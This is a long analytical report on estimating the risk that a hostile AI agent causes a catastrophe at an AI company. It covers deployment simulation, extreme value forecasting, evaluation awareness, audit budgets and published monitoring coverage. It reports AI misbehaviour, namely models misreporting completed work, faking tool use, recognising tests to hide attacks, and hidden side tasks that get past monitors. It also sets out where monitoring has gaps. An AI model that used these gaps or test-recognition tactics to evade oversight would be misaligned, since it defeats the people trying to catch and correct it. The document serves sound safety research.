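The figure of 263 million agent-hours assumes that the number of agents, N, stays at its August level for a year, which is unlikely at a company where AI is taking over more of the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic rose from effectively nothing at the start of 2026 to 26% in August. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and that the pace could increase further, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These figures don't measure the number of agents, so they don't give a growth rate for N.

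If activity starts at a yearly rate r and doubles every T years, the total over P years is

r × (T / ln 2) × (2^(P/T) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With an illustrative doubling time of six months, a year that starts at 263 million agent-hours contains about 569 million, or 2.2 times the constant figure. Two-thirds of them fall in the second half of the year, so the access rules and safeguards in force by then apply to most of the opportunities.

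The number of opportunities, N, can grow faster than the amount of work agents do. If a company doubles its agents' work and also doubles the share of tasks with sensitive access, from 5% to 10%, N quadruples. In the running example with 0.1 expected attacks, that raises the risk from about 0.5% to between 1.7% and 2%.

### When the result is near certainty

If one agent-hour in 50 million ended in a catastrophe, a single agent working without a break would cause one about every 5,700 years on average. But a company running 263 million agent-hours a year would expect 5.3 catastrophes a year, with a 99.5% probability of at least one. To bring the yearly risk down to 0.1%, the rate would have to be about one catastrophe in 263 billion agent-hours, or 30 million years of a single agent's work, and no test could measure a rate that low.

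A result like this can reflect a real danger, but it is just as likely to come from a badly defined opportunity. Someone might offer one in 50 million as a "very small" probability without much thought about the unit. Applied to 263 million hours, it gives a risk of 99.5%, while applied to 10,000 projects, it gives 0.02%. A sound estimate comes out about the same in any unit, because the rate per opportunity changes along with the number of opportunities. If the answer changes this much with the unit, the analyst hasn't yet estimated a rate.

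Filtering may also change the risk estimate. If the analyst meant to count only hours in which the agent has sensitive access and could complete the harm, and only 0.5% of hours qualify, N is about 1.3 million and the risk is 2.6%.

The company can also check its estimate against its own records, because the inputs used to predict catastrophes also give an expected number of catches. If 5% of attacks succeed uncaught and the safeguards catch 90%, then 5.3 expected catastrophes imply about 105 attacks and 95 catches in a year, assuming the company keeps using the model after each catch. A company that has caught none should doubt the attack rate, the catch rate or the assumption that its model is hostile. A catch rate far below 90% would be the most alarming explanation, so an absence of catches is not reassuring by itself.

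Even after all of this, the risk can still be close to 100%. If a hostile model would attack at one in 10,000 of a million carefully counted opportunities, the risk is 99% at a company that doesn't stop after catching an attack. The company can reduce N by taking away access that agents don't need. If the model attacked no more often at the remaining opportunities, removing that access from 90% of the tasks would cut the expected attacks from 100 to ten and the risk to 39%. At a company that always stops at the first catch, the same change would leave the risk at 5.3%.

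## Estimating how often a model will misbehave in deployment

A developer has to multiply the count of opportunities by an attack rate, a, which it would like to know before deploying the model. Researchers have two ways to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They can replay real conversations with the new model and count what goes wrong, or extrapolate from near-failures in a small test to failures in a large deployment. Both methods were designed for ordinary misbehaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool, so using either to estimate a hostile model's attack rate requires further assumptions.

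### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, forecasts a new model's behaviour from users' conversations with an earlier one. The researchers pick a random user message from ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is its forecast rate after release. Once the model is in use, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates.

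They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories cover harmful content or harmful effects on the user, such as harassment. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done. These behaviours are uncommon but not extremely rare. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

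Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate well.

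Predicting how misbehavior rates change from one model to the next is a harder test of the forecasts. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), though this is a small sample. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

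For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They revised the forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the method, but froze them before looking at the real rates. The results did not support their main hypothesis, which was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that every rate stays where it was for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no support for an improvement (p = 0.66). A second test, against forecasts derived from Challenging Prompts, favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

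The simulation had a smaller error than the simplest forecast in only three of the nine categories whose rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the eleven whose rate changed more. For example, GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. A developer about to release a model does not know which rates will change most, so a method that predicts large increases can be useful even if it is less accurate for the other categories.

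### Errors from the environment and errors from the traffic

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given a closer forecast of 11 per 100,000.

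Such a forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in deployment, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate came from the environment or from chance. They then compared the replayed rate with the rate when GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's conversations, so that only the conversations differed.

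Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated replies, which they have since fixed. Errors from the environment and from changes in traffic can also partly cancel. In a hypothetical case where the environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3 and the change in traffic makes it too high by a factor of 1.5, the forecast is too low by only a factor of 2.

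Traffic also changes during a deployment. In many categories, the weekly rate for a single model varied by more than the difference between that model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). A forecast based on one month's conversations may therefore not hold for a whole year.

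Errors of this size matter for risk when attacks are rare. In the running example, an estimated attack rate of 1 in 10 million for a hostile model gives a risk of about 0.5%. If the true rate is five times higher, the risk is 2.0% if the deployment stops at the first catch and 2.5% if it continues. If the true rate is 21 times higher, the risks are 4.5% and 10%, respectively.

### Replaying the work of agents

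In ChatGPT conversations, a model has few opportunities to cause a catastrophe inside an AI company. Agents that edit code and run commands have many more, and they are harder to simulate because their next action depends on what their tools return. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems would solve that problem, but it could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they had a third model compare a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and pick the real one. It picked the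 simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

Replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself also produced misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. This is encouraging, but forecasting a new model is harder because it may approach a task differently, which makes the original trajectory less useful for working out what the tools would have returned. The researchers give forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but don't compare them with its actual behaviour.

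Outside researchers have no access to a company's logs, so the same study also tried public data. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI traffic, and the forecasts of which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time. The study did not include a comparable test for agents, where public data would probably be a poorer guide to a company's internal work.

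### Behaviour too rare to count

Counting works only for behaviour common enough to turn up in the sample. For GPT-5.4, the OpenAI researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Even assuming their audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, they could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. A hostile model in the running example attacks less often than that, at one in 100,000 opportunities or fewer.

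Most tasks give the model no opportunity to misbehave, so the sample is even smaller than it looks. In the previous section's example company, 200 million tasks contained one million opportunities to steal the model's weights, or one in every 200 tasks. A simulation of a million tasks would contain 5,000 opportunities. If the model attacked at one in 100,000 opportunities, the simulation would contain 0.05 attacks on average, and about 95 out of 100 such simulations would contain none.

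If the count is zero, the forecast depends on the rule for handling zeros. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count, so no attacks in a million simulated opportunities becomes a rate of one in two million. The usual 95% upper bound is about three in a million. Over the million opportunities of the running example, these rates give 0.5 and 3 expected attacks. At a company that never stops, the same test result therefore gives a risk of 2.5% under the first rule and 14% under the second.

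### Extrapolating from near-failures

Extreme value forecasting gets more information out of each test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that has produced only good replies may still have a p of one in 10,000. The method uses the highest values of p among the tested queries to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

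Each elicitation probability is first converted into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher p gives a higher score. The conversion spreads out very small probabilities, and since every score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, a forecast can never come out above 100%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to follow a simple pattern. If one query in n has a score above ψ, then for large n

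log(1/n) ≈ c − β·ψ

which is a straight line with slope −β and intercept c. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast for a larger n is

ψ = (log n + c) / β

and converting the score back gives the elicitation probability that one query in n will exceed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests 999 queries. About one query in 1,000 should then score at least as high as the highest score, and about one in 100 at least as high as the tenth-highest. Suppose also that the fitted line passes through p = 1 in a million at the tenth-highest position and p = 1 in 10,000 at the highest. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in n adds 0.41 to the score. That makes β about 5.68 and c about −19.5.

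| One query in | Score (ψ) | Elicitation probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

No query in the test had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, yet the forecast for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 is about 1.7%, or 1 in 60. This forecast is sensitive to the top few scores. If the line had passed through a probability a third as large at the highest position, the forecast would be about 0.3%.

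Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires the average of p over all tasks, which is the rate at which the behaviour occurs. On the line above, this rate is about 1.3 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. A developer averaging the probabilities in a typical test of this size would therefore miss most of it.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler model, which assumes that all scores follow a bell curve. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. They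 also forecast the probability of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment, which is more directly useful for estimating risk. The average error there was a factor of about 20 for the method and 320 for the bell-curve model. The bell-curve model also underestimated about twice as often as the straight-line method, and its underestimates tended to be larger.

One of their experiments is closer to AI control. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They tried to forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer such an answer, using only test sets in which none did. The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the bell-curve forecasts were off by a factor of more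 than 10,000. But as the researchers say, a model's answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of compute. This is another weakness, since a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful reply. The method, a form of importance sampling, draws replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration. It needs a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary repeated sampling, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around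 1 in 10,000.

They put 313 harmful requests to five models and found that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behavior that appears when the request is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each. After 10,000 replies per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless rewording, of the kind that would occur naturally between users, also sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who measures p for one wording of a task therefore learns little about p for other wordings.

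Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the test and deployment requests in that experiment came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same source, which is a strong assumption.

### When the worst tasks are of a different kind

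A straight line through the highest test scores can forecast scores on the worst deployment tasks only if those tasks are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

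The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Chance variation in the top scores usually makes it somewhat too high, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that their method overestimates more often than not. Curvature in the true pattern can make the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of task that the test happens to lack is the dangerous case, because it can only make the forecast too low.

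One of their experiments deliberately creates this case. A model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are of a kind that is especially effective at getting the model to reveal it. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the model's scores on common tasks carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no method of forecasting from the common tasks will help.

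Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself until its failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training requires examples of the rare kind of task, and the researchers warn that a model may learn to lower its measured scores without becoming safer.

### From misbehaviour to attack

The rates in the OpenAI study can't be used as attack rates. GPT-5.4 misrepresented how much work it had completed in 259 of every 100,000 replies. Using that rate as *a* in the running example would predict about 2,600 attacks on the company over a million opportunities, but a model that misreports its work may never try to steal its own weights. A low rate of everyday dishonesty also doesn't show that *a* is low, because behaving well when it isn't attacking would help a hostile model stay in use.

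A simulation could include real opportunities to attack and count attacks directly. For a model that makes no effort to hide, this would give a fair estimate of a, subject to the errors already described. But a hostile model that hides may have an elicitation probability of practically zero on every test task and a high one on a few deployment tasks where an attack could really succeed. Such tasks are rare and missing from the test, so a forecaster could not detect the problem from the ten highest test scores.

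Sampling more replies to the same test task doesn't solve this problem. If the model has detected that the task is a test, its true probability of attacking there may be negligible, and even an accurate estimate of that probability doesn't measure how likely it is to attack in deployment.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, argues that even a model that is very good at recognising tests will sometimes fail to recognise one. Its probability of a catastrophic action in testing would then be tiny, but still far higher than that of a benign model, which would hardly ever take such a complex action by accident. A rough estimate would therefore be enough to tell the two apart. However, the mistakes could be too rare for any amount of sampling to find. The organisation hopes to calculate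 the probability from the model's internal structure instead, but its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling when the essay was published.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.38% of the records from real use as tests, and 5.12% of those from simulated deployment, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*.

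They also looked for signs of awareness of being tested in the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. On all the measures, simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

The effect on a measured rate is simple to calculate. If a hostile model attacks at rate a when it takes a task to be real, never attacks when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of the test tasks, then

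measured rate = a × (1 − r)

With r at 99%, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one. An analyst who knew r could correct the measured rate by dividing it by 1 − r, but a count of zero would still give a rate of zero. The measured r may also differ from the r this correction needs, because it comes from asking GPT-5.2 directly whether a record came from a test. A model in the middle of a task may not consider whether it is in a test, and a more capable model might detect cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

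The average over all tasks can hide differences between them. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. An easy opportunity to steal the model's own weights is much stranger than a changed file, so a model that suspects a test in 5% of ordinary conversations might suspect one in nearly all the tasks that matter. It may then also pass up some real opportunities, which lowers the true a, but nobody could rely on this without knowing how the model distinguishes them from tests.

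How much a clean result lowers P(hostile) also depends on how often the model recognises the simulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts with a P(hostile) of 20%, simulates 300,000 opportunities and sees no attacks. Suppose also that a hostile model would attack at 1 in 100,000 of the opportunities it believes are real. If the model cannot recognise the simulation, a hostile one would have only a 5% chance of never attacking, and P(hostile) falls to 1.2%. If it recognises 99% of the simulated opportunities, a hostile one would have a 97% chance of never attacking, and P(hostile) falls only to 19.5%. With the 5,000 opportunities in a simulation of a million tasks, P(hostile) would fall only to 19.2%, even if the model recognised none of them.

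Finally, the grader has to recognise attacks. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may reason less openly. If the grader mistakes an attack for an honest error, the measured a falls. How well simulated attacks measure the catch rate is a separate question, because in those the red team has the agent attack on purpose.

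### Why control estimates often assume the worst

If a hostile model's attack rate, a, can't be measured, the analyst can assume the value that gives the highest risk. For a developer that stops at the first catch, that risk is the ceiling of 1 − S, or 5.3% in the running example, and calculating it requires no forecast of the model's behaviour.

If the developer never stops the deployment, the worst case is that the model attacks at every opportunity, and over a million opportunities at least one attack is almost certain to succeed for any realistic u. A developer that intends to continue after catching an attack therefore has to justify a particular value of a, but neither forecasting method can provide one for a model that may be hiding its intentions.

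The assumption may greatly overstate the risk. If the true attack rate were 1 in 10 million, the ceiling would be eleven times the actual risk of 0.48%. The assumption can also be less cautious than it seems, if a model that attacks very rarely can choose to attack where the safeguards are weakest.

Forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour still have a place in the calculation, in the separate term for catastrophes that a model causes by mistake. A model has no reason to hide its mistakes from a test, because it doesn't know that it is going to make them. Suppose that the catastrophe is the permanent loss of critical data, which could happen through carelessness or on purpose. All the inputs are again illustrative. A simulation suggests that a benign model would make a sufficiently serious mistake at 1 in 10 million of a million opportunities, and the safeguards miss 5% of such mistakes, so the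 risk from a benign model is 0.5%. A hostile model gets the worst-case figure of 5.3%. With P(hostile) at 20%, the total is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5.3% ≈ 1.5%

If the real rate of mistakes is five times the simulation's estimate, the total rises to about 3.0%, and mistakes account for almost two-thirds of it.

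## Catch rates when only some activity can be reviewed

In the running example, the safeguards catch 90% of a hostile model's attacks. A control evaluation can produce such a figure by counting an attack as caught whenever the monitor flags it. In a real deployment, the attack has to reach the monitor, and then somebody has to read what the monitor flagged, recognise the attack and stop it before it does harm. Some attacks get through at each stage, so the catch rate to use in the risk formulas can be much lower than the one from the evaluation.

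### How the audit budget determines the catch rate

The audit budget, b, is the share of honest trajectories that the monitor may flag. Almost all trajectories in a deployment contain no attack, so b sets the reviewers' workload. At b = 1%, one million trajectories give about 10,000 reviews, which would take one person about a year at an illustrative ten minutes each. If the million trajectories contain ten attacks, as in one version of the running example, the reviewers will read at least 1,000 honest trajectories for every attack they see.

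The share of attacks that a given budget catches depends on how far the attacks' scores lie above the honest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the average attack scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average honest trajectory. The share of attacks above the cutoff is then

Φ(2.5 − z)

where z is the height of the cutoff above the honest average, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle. At b = 1%, z is 2.33, and the monitor flags 57% of attacks.

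| Audit budget (b) | Reviews per million trajectories | Share of attacks flagged | Points gained per extra 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 28% | – |
| 1% | 10,000 | 57% | 32 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 67% | 10 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 80% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 89% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 95% | 0.6 |

Increasing the review budget has diminishing returns because reviewers see the most suspicious trajectories first, and attacks are more common among those than among the rest. Lowering the cutoff adds trajectories that look increasingly ordinary. A monitor that couldn't distinguish attacks from honest work would flag the same share of both, so a 5% review budget would catch 5% of attacks.

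The review budget is only an estimate. If a developer sets a 1% cutoff using 1,000 honest trajectories, only ten lie above it. The true share of honest work above that cutoff could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%, or 5,000 to 17,000 reviews per million honest trajectories. The range is wider if everyday work differs from the honest trajectories in the test.

With a fixed number of reviews, a developer usually catches more attacks by monitoring more of the trajectories than by reviewing a larger share of a smaller set. Suppose the reviewers can handle 10,000 trajectories out of a million. If the monitor scores all of them, b is 1% and it flags 57% of attacks. If it scores only a random quarter, b is 4% within that quarter, and the monitor flags 77% of the attacks there but only 19% of all attacks. Scoring all the trajectories takes four times as much computing power.

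### Stronger agents and stronger monitors

The gap between the two sets of scores depends on which models are used as the agent and the monitor. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to complete a software task while secretly doing a second, unrelated one. The monitor was told only about the main task. It read the record of the agent's work and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR set the cutoff so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs without a second task.

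More capable monitors caught more of the side tasks, and more capable agents got more of them past the monitor. METR measured capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When the monitor could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent would finish the side task without setting off an alarm. A catch rate is therefore specific to a pair of agent and monitor. A company that gives its staff a stronger agent but keeps the old monitor should expect d to fall, and has to measure it again. METR's progress report for that winter adds that such measurements can inform METR's view of which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply a company could run them.

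Access to the agent's written reasoning also greatly increased the catch rate for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The average across the monitors tested was 52% without the reasoning and 80% with it. These percentages cover only the runs in which the agent completed the side task, so they are close to the share of otherwise successful attacks that a monitor flags, which is the figure needed for a risk estimate. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because they already caught it very often without the summaries.

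The results are preliminary. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks, some as harmless as counting the fruits in a list. It did not train the agents to hide what they were doing, and most of them behaved very suspiciously. A more careful agent might escape detection more often than these figures suggest, although METR also expects better instructions to improve the monitors. The trends are more useful than the percentages, which aren't suitable as estimates for a developer's own systems.

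### From a flag to a catch

The catch rate in a deployment is the product of four factors:

d = coverage × flagging × recognition × timeliness

- Coverage is the share of attacks that happen in activity the monitor reads.
- Flagging is the share of those attacks that score above the cutoff and pass any later filters.
- Recognition is the share of flagged attacks that the reviewer identifies as attacks.
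- Timeliness is the share of recognised attacks that the developer stops before the harm happens.

Suppose the monitor reads 25% of the activity and flags 90% of the attacks it reads, and reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged attacks (all figures are illustrative). The product is 18%, so d is at most 18%, and lower if some responses come too late. A developer that used the 90% from the test would overstate d at least fivefold. A monitor that flagged every attack it read would raise the limit on d only to 20%, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 36%.

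A lower d also means a higher u, because some attacks the safeguards miss will succeed. In the running example, the safeguards miss 10% of attacks and half of those succeed, so u is 5%. If they miss 82% and half of those succeed, u is 41%. For a developer that stops at the first catch, the ceiling on risk rises from 5.3% to 69%. An analyst who corrected d but left u at 5% would get a ceiling of only 22%.

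*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, asks companies to publish almost exactly these factors. "Offline" monitoring happens after the agent has acted. The paper asks for the share of model outputs that a company monitors, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Synthetic attacks are transcripts that the company creates to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take. They need to resemble real attacks, or the measured rates mean little.

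GovAI found that outsiders could not judge how effective monitoring was overall at either of the two companies that had published anything about it. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks the later filters passed on to a person. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour.

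The same weakness can affect any estimate that multiplies the factors. The developer has to measure each factor on attacks that the earlier stages passed on, and an attack that barely exceeds the monitor's cutoff will probably look fairly harmless to a reviewer too. If the developer measured recognition on blatant examples, the 80% is too high for the attacks that reviewers will see.

Raising the audit budget can make reviewers worse at recognising attacks by leaving less time for each review. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example have one year of working time in total for a million trajectories. They have ten minutes for each review at b = 1%, but only two at b = 5%. If this lowers the share of reviewed attacks they recognise from 80% to 50%, the share of all attacks they recognise drops from 46% to 40%, even though the monitor flags more attacks.

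A developer can plant attacks in the stream of activity and count how many the reviewers escalate, which avoids multiplying uncertain factors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such a measure, end-to-end detection efficacy, which accounts for gaps in coverage, monitor failures and human reviewer failures together. The separate factors are still worth measuring so that the developer can see what to fix.

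The paper's other proposed measure is the time from an agent's action to the company's remedy. This is the sum of the wait for the monitor to raise a flag, the wait for someone to review the flag, and the time the company then takes to act. One monitoring system can have very different catch rates for different catastrophes, because some harms become irreversible sooner than others. Suppose the total time averages seven days and follows an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and a few are very long. If a theft of weights becomes irreversible after one day, the company responds in time in 13% of cases, and the 18% above becomes a catch rate of 2.4%. If the harm is a change to code that the company can safely reverse within 30 days, it responds in time in 99% of cases, and d stays at about 18%.

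Some real delays in detection have been long. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Anthropic did not notice the three incidents in which models under evaluation reached real computer systems until it carried out a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. A follow-up letter to the company from the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists the period covered by the 141,006 runs in that review among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. Outsiders need those dates to work out how long an incident went unnoticed.

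### From steps to whole trajectories

A monitor that scores each step of an attack separately gets several chances to catch it. With an independent catch rate of d at each of k steps, the probability of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − d)^k

A catch rate of 18% per step converts to 86% over ten steps. This conversion applies only to rates that the developer measured per step. Olmo and colleagues' catch rates already cover whole trajectories, so converting them would count the same chances of a catch twice.

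The steps are often not independent. If a company chooses at random which trajectories to monitor, one decision covers all ten steps, and an attack in an unmonitored trajectory has no chance of being noticed at any of them. The result depends on which of the factors get a fresh chance at each step. With the same 25%, 90% and 80% as before, and every response in time, the possibilities for a ten-step attack are:

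| What gets a fresh, independent chance at each step | Catch rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one sampling decision, one score and one review | 18% |
| Flagging and recognition, but not sampling | 25% |
| Sampling, but not flagging or recognition | 68% |
| All three | 86% |

If the company makes one sampling decision for the whole trajectory, the catch rate can't exceed the coverage, however many chances the monitor gets after that. If the company samples each step separately, coverage matters much less, and the catch rate is limited by attacks that the monitor or the reviewer would misjudge every time.

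Averages can also mislead here. Suppose the monitor has a 36% chance per step of catching an attack if it is one of half the possible kinds, and no chance if it is one of the others. The average catch rate is still 18% per step, but over ten steps the overall rate is only 49%, because additional steps don't help the monitor catch the attacks it always misses.

Only the chances before the harm count towards d. If the damage happens at the sixth of ten steps, the monitor has five useful chances, and the 86% falls to 63%. A later catch may still lead the developer to withdraw the model and so prevent another attack.

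### Published figures on coverage and review

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives unusually detailed figures for the company's internal monitoring. They describe the position in mid-July. In the passage that thezvi quotes, one monitor reads only the model's output, while another also reads the prompts, which contain the instructions and earlier context. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same sampling rates:

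| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning output from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other reasoning output with signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls in the most common coding software | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| Remaining traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

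The monitor that reads prompts also covers everything the output-only monitor flags. It reads about half of the text from common agent software at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. That is about twice the 25% sampling rate, probably in part because the prompt at each step repeats earlier steps, giving the same text several chances to be sampled. If each step were sampled independently at 25%, text that appeared in two prompts would have a 44% chance of being sampled at least once, and text that appeared in three would have a 58% chance.

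This table doesn't give a single coverage figure. Coverage in the formula is the share of attacks that occur in monitored activity, which may differ greatly from the share of traffic that is monitored. The security blog points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. It also describes how unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake, which is how the company learned about those agents.

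Anthropic said in its April risk update that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. On 31 August it announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use of its frontier models. The lower rates in the table are therefore at least partly out of date, but the announcement gives no new percentages. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic is outside its monitoring, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). With 99.9% coverage and the illustrative 90% and 80% from before, d would be about 72%. But 0.1% of ten million trajectories is still 10,000, and outsiders can't tell from an average over all traffic whether those trajectories include sensitive work.

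People review far less of the activity than monitors do. At Anthropic, automated filters remove common false alarms and summarise the most worrying cases before researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. The company's September figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so researchers read about one in every one to two million. If a trajectory is instead an hour of an agent's work, 30,000 agents produce about five million a week, and researchers read about one in 100,000. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%.

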